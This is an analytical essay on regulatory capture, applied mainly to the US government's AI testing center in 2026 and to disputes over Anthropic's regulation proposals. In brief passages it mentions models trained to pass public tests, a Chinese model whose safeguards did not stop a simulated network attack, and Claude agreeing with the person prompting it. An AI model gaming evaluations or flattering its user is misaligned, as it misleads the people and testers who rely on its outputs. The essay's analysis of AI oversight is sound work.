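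Political control explains the pace of leasing and permits much better than it explains this rule. Legislators from the Gulf wanted more drilling, but they probably had no view on how a regulation should describe well pressure. To separate political influence from industry influence, an investigator could collect technical decisions on which politicians had expressed no preference, and ask independent engineers whether the industry's wording was weaker than what they would have written themselves. If it usually was, political control would be a poor explanation. If it was not, the agency may have lacked the expertise to write its own rules. The existing evidence suggests that politicians and the industry both shaped the agency, but it doesn't show how much each contributed to the spill.

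### Mine safety

When politicians and an industry want the same thing, it helps to study a period in which the politicians changed. *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture* (Gordon and Hafer, 2014) does this for the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American mines. "Forbearance" here means going easy on powerful companies. The paper treats an agency as a chain of command that runs from elected officials through political appointees to civil servants. If the people at the top change, or change their goals, those below should behave differently too, even if the industry stays the same.

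Counting citations, the notices inspectors issue for violations, is not enough to test this. If a stricter director takes over, mine operators may fix hazards before inspectors arrive, and citations might fall from, say, 100 a month to 80 even though inspectors have become tougher. Gordon and Hafer therefore had to allow for strategic behavior. The evidence in their chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book includes how often operators contested citations, mining accidents during the George W. Bush years, and media coverage of mine safety.

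According to Moss and Carpenter's summary, political appointees measurably affected what the agency did, beyond the industry's influence, and public attention to mine safety also shaped enforcement. The effect of public attention is ambiguous, because even a captured agency might get tough after a disaster to head off stricter laws. The appointees' effect is harder to explain by capture alone, unless the mining companies had helped choose them. Neither result rules out industry influence.

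More recent events in mine safety show how weak resources and politics could also be mistaken for capture. The agency's budget has stayed relatively flat for decades, and inspectors told Louisville Public Media (2025) that they could barely keep up with routine inspections. In May 2026 the Trump administration fired a member of the separate commission that hears disputes over mine citations, closed its Pittsburgh office and dismissed dozens of staff. Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reports that attorneys expected mine operators to wait longer for decisions. A tight budget and the administration's cuts would be enough to explain late inspections and unresolved citations, even if mining companies had no influence. A capture claim would need evidence that the companies had sought the cuts.

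### When only the industry understands the subject

Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries began with the debate after the 2007 financial crisis. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty, 2014) describes how some reformers wanted to break up large banks, opponents wanted the government to stay out, and Congress took a middle course that gave regulators more capacity and power. That course depends on regulators' ability to understand what banks are doing.

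McCarty (2017), in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, uses a mathematical model in which a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows much more than the agency about what each policy would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As the subject becomes more complex, the model's results move closer to what the firm wants, even though nobody has bribed or misled the agency. If the agency and the firm want different things, the firm also puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears the agency will use that work against it, which leaves the agency with less to learn from.

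Suppose a developer invents a test of whether its model hides information from users, and no one else can run the test. A testing body could adopt it and set a much stricter pass mark, but other developers would then have a reason not to invent such tests. A public-spirited body might accept the developer's pass mark so that developers keep producing informative tests, but to outsiders it would look as if the body had let a company grade itself.

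The model is a weaker defense for a body that has other ways to learn. Moss and Carpenter caution that it covers only a certain kind of complexity, and that American drug regulation has overcome the problem. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug until the company supplies good evidence. A testing body without a veto can't do that, but it can examine open-weight models without permission, hire people who have trained large models, and compare its results with those of independent evaluators. If it does none of this when it could, complexity is a weak excuse for deferring to developers.

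Some writers would call the same situation capture. *Structural Reform as Antidote to Complexity Capture* (Weber 2012) treats even good-faith reliance on industry's information as a danger. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, uses "informational capture" to describe cases where most of the people who inform a regulator share one perspective, and considers technically complex industries especially prone to it. Under Carpenter and Moss's three-part test, reliance that results only from the subject's difficulty is not capture, because the industry did nothing to cause it. If a developer withholds access so that the body has to accept its figures, that could supply the missing action and intent.

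### How much an observation should change the estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows why the rival explanations matter so much. The rule depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times likelier an observation is if companies have captured the body than if they haven't:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

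Suppose an investigator starts with a 20 percent probability of capture, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. An observation that is 1.2 times as likely under capture as without it raises the odds to 0.3 and the probability to 0.3/1.3, or about 23 percent. An observation that is ten times as likely under capture raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.5 and the probability to about 71 percent.

Counting bodies gives the same results. Suppose 20 out of 100 testing bodies are captured. If 60 percent of the captured bodies and 50 percent of the others employ former company staff, that is 12 captured bodies and 40 others, so 23 percent of the bodies employing former staff are captured. If half of the captured bodies but only 5 percent of the others have dropped a test at a developer's private request against their own scientists' advice, that is 10 captured bodies and 4 others, so 71 percent of the bodies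 that dropped a test this way are captured.

These ratios are assumptions, because nobody has a set of testing bodies, some known to be captured and some known not to be, from which to measure them. The table sorts some possible observations by whether the rival explanations would account for them nearly as well as capture does.

| Observation about a testing body | Assumed ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
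| Some of its evaluators used to work at AI companies | 1.2 | Any body that needs people who have trained large models will hire them |
| It has stopped publishing findings on named models | 1.2 | A political order, a staff shortage or a security concern could have the same effect |
| Its guidance resembles what developers asked for | 1.2 | The public may want the same thing, or the body may have no other source of information |
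| It dropped a test at a developer's private request, over its scientists' written objections, when it had the money to run the test and no order to stop | 10 | The records make politics, weak resources and honest agreement unlikely |
| It withheld findings that an independent security reviewer considers harmless, but only when the developer had objected | 10 | Security concerns and staff shortages would not follow developers' objections |
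| It repeated a developer's safety figures after its own tests had contradicted them | 10 | The body did not depend on the developer for the facts |

Thirteen independent observations, each with a ratio of 1.2, have about the same effect as one with a ratio of ten. Weak observations are also seldom independent. Former company staff, frequent meetings and friendly emails may all result from how few people work in AI testing, so multiplying their ratios would count that fact several times.

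A likelihood ratio can also change as the investigator learns more. If it turns out that a minister ordered the body to stop publishing, its silence is no longer evidence that the body was captured. Other observations lower the probability of capture. If an uncaptured body is five times as likely as a captured one to publish a damaging finding over a major developer's objections, seeing the body do so lowers the probability of capture from 20 percent to about 5 percent.

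The starting probability is also an assumption, and it should be lower for strong capture, which Moss and Carpenter consider far less common than weak capture. An observation ten times more likely under capture than without it raises a starting probability of 5 percent to only about 34 percent, but raises 50 percent to about 91 percent. Two people can therefore agree on how strongly an email points to capture and still disagree about whether the body is captured, so an investigator should publish the starting probability and the likelihood ratios for others to dispute.

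## A worked diagnosis of the US government's AI testing center

Between April and November 2026, the US testing center lost two directors, received an order to stop publishing reports on the models it tests, and began reporting informally to the White House. ABC News reports that some critics worry officials could mute its findings out of deference to the tech industry. The evidence points more strongly to political control than to capture by AI companies. But industry figures did intervene in the presidential order on pre-release testing, and that needs to be judged separately.

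### The record since 2023

The original institute started with a consortium of more than 200 organizations, which Taylor credits with spreading shared practices on child safety, biodefense and labeling synthetic material. It signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of one model from each company. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency, as the Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

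When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he also assigned it to investigate malign influence through foreign AI systems. The center renegotiated both agreements to match its new directives, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In July the administration's AI Action Plan directed the center to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". The center released reports on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026.

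In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department said it had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns was replaced because the White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic. Fall resigned in July, and NDTV reports that the administration did not disclose why. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the center still had no permanent leader in November.

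Meanwhile, the center gained access to more companies. The Commerce Department announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, then removed the section of its website describing them the same month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. They must also design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to qualify. The order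 gives NIST a consulting role but doesn't mention the center.

A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, and that the directive came amid concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was expected to keep testing and to share results inside the government.

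The pause was only partial. The center later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. On July 23, it and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. The AP's November description of the center as having stopped publishing its research may fit the following months better than the summer.

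The center's reporting line to the White House predates the November news. In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to co-manage the center about six months earlier. That puts the invitation around April, when Burns lost the job and well before the publication pause. Reuters also reported that three senior officials from the center would now move to the White House and report to the two men. In November, two former government officials told the AP that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All of this comes from anonymous sources, but they describe the same direction of change.

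### Which baseline to use

The center has no statute, so the diagnosis starts with its written instructions. They contain no clear duty to publish findings about American models. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't require publication, and the Action Plan's instruction to publish applies to Chinese models. Someone who uses only these documents as a baseline can't count the center's silence about American models as a departure from it.

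A different omission looks worse when judged by the same documents. In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited reports that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered content manipulation. He contrasted this with the Action Plan's instruction (Khanna, 2026). The words "as appropriate" leave the center some discretion, but it came closer here to neglecting a written task than anywhere else in its record. American developers had no obvious reason to want this omission, since findings of censorship in Chinese products would help them win customers.

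An investigator needs a wider baseline to judge the center's silence about American models. Under that baseline, the center should test leading models from every major developer before release and publish a summary of each result, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The joint tests of 2024 show that the center once met the publication requirement for at least some models, and the British institute's practice shows that a government body can still meet it for much more capable ones.

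The standard also has support from people with different interests. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in June to let the center publish "to the extent possible". In his U.S. Senate letter (2026), he argues that open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe models. Taylor wants a public tier of evaluations alongside the classified one. He answers the objection that publishing tests shows adversaries what to evade by arguing that the algorithms protecting federal systems are also public, and that people trust them partly for that reason.

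His comparison with cryptography is imperfect, because a good encryption algorithm stays secure when everyone knows how it works, whereas a developer can train a model to pass a test whose questions are public. But this is a reason to keep the questions secret, and a center could still publish the score. If a security expert showed that even short summaries gave attackers real help, the baseline would have to change, and the pause might count as good policy.

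### What became weaker

By this baseline, publication weakened in 2026, but it is harder to say by how much. Both earlier reports that Budd cites are about DeepSeek, so the center may have cut back on reports about American models long before anyone told it to pause. To measure the decline, an investigator would need a complete list of the models the center has tested since 2023, with the date of each report or the reason there was none.

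There is less evidence that the testing itself became weaker. Two people familiar with the center's role told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as before. The Kimi K3 assessment supports their account. The testers ran American models for comparison with system-level safeguards switched off, which measures what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. This would probably have been difficult if the center had lost developers' cooperation.

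The results were also informative. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The text names the Chinese models but gives only an average for the American ones.

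The center seems to have lost influence over decisions. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Transformer, the center had apparently tested the model involved days earlier, but its evaluation had little effect on what happened. Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the center. The center may have missed them or reported its findings privately. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing its test plans and how long it worked on each model.

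### What the companies did

The best evidence of industry action concerns the executive order. Trump invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on May 21 and canceled it about three hours beforehand. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the venture capitalist David Sacks had persuaded the White House to cancel. Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, phoned the president that morning. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he conveyed a worry in parts of the industry that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead.

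The president then signed a weaker order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, compares it with the May draft. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to other partners, and the signed order gives it 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the change a minor win for the industry, because the rest of the text was largely unchanged and included parts that companies disliked.

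This evidence covers much of what a capture claim requires: a request, a powerful official who heard it, and a change within two weeks in the direction the companies wanted. But Trump may not have needed much persuading. One source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026), and Trump said publicly that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks's closeness to both the president and the industry also makes the episode hard to classify.

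The harm to the public is uncertain too. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the 90-day draft was worth its drawbacks, but recognize that it would have delayed participating companies. They also doubt that the center had enough staff for the work, because developers had recently released six models within three months. The public lost little if a well-funded team could find the serious problems in 30 days, but the cut was harmful if the team needed 60. The order is also a single decision, while capture in the strict sense has to be repeated.

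There is no comparable evidence for the publication pause, and no developer is on record as asking for it. OpenAI had called for a stronger center only a week before the pause became public. It also asked policymakers to give the center more money and, according to Semafor, had supported the May order. None of this is quite a request for more publication, since a company can want a well-funded tester and still hope it publishes little. But OpenAI's public position doesn't suggest that it wanted a weak center.

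In early May, Musk's company xAI agreed to let the center test its models, but two weeks later he reportedly helped stop an order that would have built on such agreements. One explanation is that he accepted testing as long as he could leave whenever he liked. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind instead proposed a testing organization funded by the leading developers. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured.

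The leaders of the largest AI companies also met the president directly. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that he announced this new White House group the following week. The timing would be stronger evidence of capture if we knew what the companies had asked for.

### Whether officials had their own reasons

Political control fits the sequence of events well. Cairncross reportedly began sharing management of the center in the spring, was among the officials who told it to pause its reports in June, and was due to have some of its senior staff reporting to him in October. The White House explained the October move by saying that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leadership closer to White House decisions on AI. Even if this explanation is true, it describes political control.

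The administration has also acted against developers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours of the June 12 directive it shut off both models worldwide. The restrictions lasted 18 days. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. In an August letter, five Democratic senators complained that these decisions were opaque and unpredictable and could drive customers to Chinese models (U.S. Senate, 2026). A White House fully captured by the AI industry would be unlikely to treat two of the industry's largest companies this way.

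However, the industry's interests are divided. Musk and Zuckerberg compete with Anthropic, and a company can gain when the government takes a rival's product off the market. The Post's account of Burns's removal also suggests hostility to one developer in particular. To show capture, an investigator would need evidence that a rival had asked for the removal or the restrictions. The removal also doesn't fit the usual worry about the revolving door well. Anyone who treats both hiring and firing a former developer employee as signs of capture needs to say what would count as evidence against capture.

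The security explanation for the pause is plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the center could publish results for a Chinese model. Officials were building a classified test of hacking ability and may have wanted to avoid publishing similar results until they had decided what to keep secret. But the center then published the hacking results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and reported that the model's safeguards didn't stop it, days before the model was due to become available for download. This would help an attacker choose a tool at least as much as a summary of a model behind working safeguards would.

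One possible explanation is a wish to protect American companies from embarrassment. Another is competition with China, which was on the center's list of focus areas in March. Both predict reports about Chinese models and silence about American ones, but they differ on findings that make an American company look good. Officials trying to protect companies would have no reason to withhold those findings, so withheld reports praising American safeguards would count against capture.

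Lack of money explains the center's limited output better than it explains the pause. The center has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer, including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. A House bill would raise its funding to $20 million. A spending rule stopped lawmakers from going higher, so that limit isn't evidence of industry pressure, and OpenAI was asking for more. The administration also didn't give the new work only to agencies in better condition. CISA, which shares responsibility for the classified test, has lost a third of its staff under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

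The center does rely on companies for some of its tools. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark in October in partnership with the center. But the hacking benchmark in the Kimi K3 assessment came from Carnegie Mellon University, and the center ran the tests with the British. Information dependence could become a problem in chemistry, but it doesn't explain why the center stopped releasing its own results.

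### The British institute over the same period

Britain's AI Security Institute is a useful comparison because it tests models from some of the same American developers on the same voluntary terms. It also dropped "Safety" from its name a few months before the American center did. Two such similar changes so close together suggest a shared cause, such as a new political mood or the same companies lobbying both governments. The renaming is therefore weak evidence about who controls the American center.

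The publication pause happened only in the United States. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, UK AISI published its own results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which described the model as a step up over earlier ones in a field that was already improving fast. In July, UK AISI published hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Anthropic had been determined to keep government findings about its models out of public view, it could have threatened to withdraw access from the British too, but there is no sign that it did.

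Closeness to political leaders can't be the whole explanation for the pause, because the British institute is also close to its country's leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 the institute appointed an interim director from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Neither connection stopped it from publishing. In Washington, by contrast, officials with authority over the center told it to pause.

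The comparison has limits. The British institute has much more funding and more than three times the center's staff, so it would probably publish more anyway. American developers also have more at stake and more influence in Washington, so they may have sought secrecy there but not in London. With only two countries, one unusual official could explain the whole difference. The comparison is still evidence against the idea that developers everywhere insist on secrecy as a condition of access.

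### How likely it is that companies caused the pause

Likelihood ratios, again assumed, give a rough idea of how strongly the evidence supports the claim that AI companies were behind the pause. Suppose the starting probability is 20 percent, or odds of 0.25. The center's reported silence about Chinese censorship is perhaps half as likely if companies were behind the changes as if they were not, since they gained nothing from it, so its ratio is 0.5. The continued British reports on the same developers' models count against the claim less strongly, at 0.7, because companies might have lobbied only in Washington. The publication of Chinese results and not American ones supports the claim, with a ratio of 1.5.

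Together these change the odds to about 0.13, a probability of about 12 percent. Someone who thinks the censorship findings are irrelevant would drop the factor of 0.5 and get about 21 percent. Both figures are far from proof but too high to dismiss the charge. A single email, sent before the directive went out, in which a developer asked Cairncross's office to stop the reports would matter far more than any of these assumptions. With a likelihood ratio of ten, it would raise the probability from 12 percent to about 57 percent.

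### Verdicts

The table grades each charge separately, because the same evidence can be strong for one and irrelevant to another.

| Charge | Verdict in December 2026 | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Political control of the center | Well supported | Several reports describe White House officials managing it, pausing its reports and moving its staff |
| Corrosive capture of the center by AI companies | Not shown, and less likely than political control | Publication became weaker, but nobody has shown that a company asked for this |
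| Industry influence on the executive order | Probable, but short of capture | Industry figures objected and the review window shrank; the harm is disputed and this was one decision |
| Entry-barrier capture | Not shown | Early access for "trusted partners" could favor insiders, but the order is voluntary and the harshest action hit an established company |
| Cultural capture | Impossible to judge so far | Some staff come from developers, but nobody has tested whether this affects their findings |
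| Strong capture | Unlikely | The center still tests models and publishes some useful results, and it issues no public approvals that could mislead buyers |

The most useful missing documents are the June directive and the messages that led to it. If they show that officials began with a security concern and consulted no developer, the case for corrosive capture becomes very weak. If they show instead that a company proposed the pause, the investigator could begin to investigate whether the company knew the pause would harm the public.

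The text of the five developers' agreements is nearly as important. A clause letting a developer block publication would show that the companies had power over the center's reports, and its drafting history would show who wanted it. The center's unpublished reports and developers' comments on them would show whether the center withheld favorable findings about American models as well as unfavorable ones. For the executive order, the comparable records are the drafts between May 21 and June 2 and any technical advice on whether 30 days was enough. To assess entry-barrier capture, an investigator would need to know how the government chose the trusted partners and whether smaller companies applied.

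Some of these records may be hard to get. Khanna asked Lutnick for the specific reasons Burns was removed, the web page was deleted and publication was halted, and set a deadline of September 1. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for documents on the voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Despite the agreement, Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Governments withhold records for many reasons, so the refusal isn't evidence of capture, but it prevents the charge from being proved or disproved.

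## Capture claims used as arguments against regulating AI

In public debate, people mostly use "regulatory capture" to describe AI rules that don't exist yet. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would let the government block dangerous models. The venture capitalist David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The law hadn't passed and no agency existed to enforce it, so there were no decisions to check for a shift toward the industry. Sacks was predicting whom a law would favor, which requires different evidence from a claim that the US testing center has been captured.

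### Who makes the charge

Since at least October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied that the company was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). The investor Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025).

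A week after Sacks's post, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) pointed to SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they are among its most important customers. This argument is weaker, since most of the startups that buy Anthropic's models are not the ones that might compete with it by training their own.

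By August 2026 Sacks was objecting to any AI agency. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he compared such an agency to the state offices that license American drivers, and predicted that it would keep models waiting in long queues and handicap the United States against China.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged the leading companies to slow down together and give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, replied that they were free to slow down, and told them to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). "I think this is becoming a panic," he said (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers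 to ensure their tech is safe*). He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which had helped set off the alarm (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

Conservative writers took up the argument, most fully the columnist Erick Erickson in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He argues that large companies can afford the fixed cost of audits but startups can't, so a federal approval process based on model size would suit Anthropic. He thinks Meta would lose most, because its openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Erickson discloses that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote nearly all of the column and concluded that the events looked like a capture campaign. The facts in the column can be checked, but Claude's agreement with the person prompting it is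 not evidence of capture.

Critics on the left use the same phrase. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to deny that AI needs regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The progressive commentator Willies (2026), in *AI Companies Want Government to Save Their Business Model—Not Humanity*, suspects that companies with soaring costs and weak profits want the government to rescue them. Erickson makes nearly the same point from the right, citing billions of dollars in losses at Anthropic and OpenAI. This explanation fits Anthropic less well than it used to, since the company had positive adjusted operating income in its latest completed quarter, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Kahn.

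The two camps fear different results. Sacks and Erickson expect rules that small companies can't afford, which would be entry-barrier capture. Critics who object to companies writing their own rules usually expect weak rules, which would be corrosive capture. Birhane and colleagues, who called capture an emergency after cataloging the industry's methods, are closer to the second camp.

Both arguments can cite SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. A critic on the left can fairly object that a company helped to draft a law that governs it. But the exemption is evidence against the conservative version, because it did not benefit Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year. A critic who calls the exemption corrosive capture would have to show that the law left out a developer whose models were dangerous.

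### Three different claims

People use "regulatory capture" for at least three claims about AI, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What critics have offered |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed law would shut out competitors | The law's text, the cost of complying for companies of different sizes, and whether a cheaper rule would protect the public as well | An argument that compliance is a fixed cost, without figures |
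| AI companies have captured an existing body | All three parts of Carpenter and Moss's test | For the US center, a real decline in publication but no company request behind it |
| AI companies would capture any future body | How often industries have captured similar regulators, how badly, and whether the public would have been better off without them | Historical examples and general theory |

Erickson moves between these claims without saying so. He opens with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which he says approved no new major airline in 40 years, and ends with predictions about an AI agency. Even in the Board's case, Carpenter and Moss found no proof that the airlines had deliberately brought about the policy.

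Evidence that a proposed law would shut out competitors does not by itself establish capture, because Congress may still reject or rewrite the proposal. A company that proposes a self-serving law has tried to influence policy, and that attempt is worth exposing.

### Who would pay under Amodei's proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models:

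1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally.
2. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
4. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build future ones.
5. The government could block a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

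Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the power to stop training something close to a license to train.

Sacks objects that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan fails for the "long tail of small custom models" in businesses. The second objection is wrong under the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, which defines the frontier companies that the November essay is about. A company would be covered only if it developed models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train and also had either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. A firm with $40 million in revenue that adapts models for hospitals would be exempt.

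His argument is stronger for ambitious newcomers. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of its revenue on compliance. Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 percent, since its revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to Kahn. The law would also cover a startup with no revenue if it trained a large enough model and spent $1.2 billion a year on research. An Anthropic official told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup reaching the revenue threshold, but WIRED wrote that a handful arguably could. Those startups are the most likely to threaten Anthropic, but they could also build models as dangerous as Anthropic's, so exempting them would undermine the law.

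The revenue threshold has risen, which favors smaller companies. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025) reports that Anthropic suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in July 2025. Anthropic's revenue was far above both figures when it proposed the higher one, so the change helped only other companies. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden small rivals, although it may also have been an easy way to win over opponents.

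The exemption could shrink again. Anthropic's framework suggests adding a capability threshold if dangerous models become cheaper to train, and that threshold might cover smaller developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills usually set high thresholds, whereas the EU can designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk. There is also a safety argument for covering small developers, since VandeHei and Allen point out that people can strip the safeguards from models they download. A law that exempts small developers to help competition may therefore protect the public less.

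The waiting period would probably disadvantage the leading company most, because it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The power to block models could have the opposite effect. If every company had to stop at the same capability level until it had adequate safeguards, a company that had already spent heavily on safety research might be allowed to continue first. Anthropic could plausibly expect to be that company.

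Anthropic has voluntarily accepted some of these burdens by adopting a 14-day waiting period and postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait would delay automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout, and that the training postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These burdens are real but much smaller than those Amodei wants the law to impose. Parekh relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have expected protection from competitors or simply thought the costs were low.

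### Liability and the cartel charge

Sacks's complaint that the companies want an approval process in place of product liability does not fit Anthropic's published position. Its June framework rules out immunity for companies that comply, and in November Amodei repeated that compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses that statement. Amodei also wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one. A company mainly seeking legal protection would probably ask for immunity and for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws.

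The cartel charge has more support. In his September essay, Amodei accepts that some coordination would need government help for legal reasons, and he presents a coordinated slowdown as a way to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sacks has reason to be suspicious, because antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

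But Sacks also told the companies that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and competitors who did so might need the legal protection he wants to deny them. Ball (2025), who opposes a central AI regulator, notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that even sharing safety information can put developers at risk under antitrust law, so they need a government or private intermediary. An investigator would need to see what the companies discussed to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. An agreement on security tests would support Amodei's account, whereas an agreement on prices or customers would support Sacks's.

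### Which companies support the plan

So far, the largest developers have mostly endorsed regulation in general. If the plan obviously favored them, they would have good reason to endorse the plan itself. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI's capabilities, but Parekh notes that they named no role for government or means of enforcement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that "there is no path forward without regulation". *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

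This pattern is only weak evidence against the charge. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may simply want regulation to block new competitors, and large developers' vague support would fit that motive. The views of people without a model to sell are more informative. Lifland supports the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and wants a longer waiting period than Amodei does. His support shows that someone can favor these rules without expecting to profit from them, though it doesn't prove that the plan is good.

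Sacks's charge is wrong about small custom models under the terms Anthropic has published, but it is plausible for the few startups that can afford to train frontier models. To make a strong argument about those startups, he would need an estimate of compliance costs and an alternative rule that protects the public about as well for less money.

### Predicting that companies would capture any regulator

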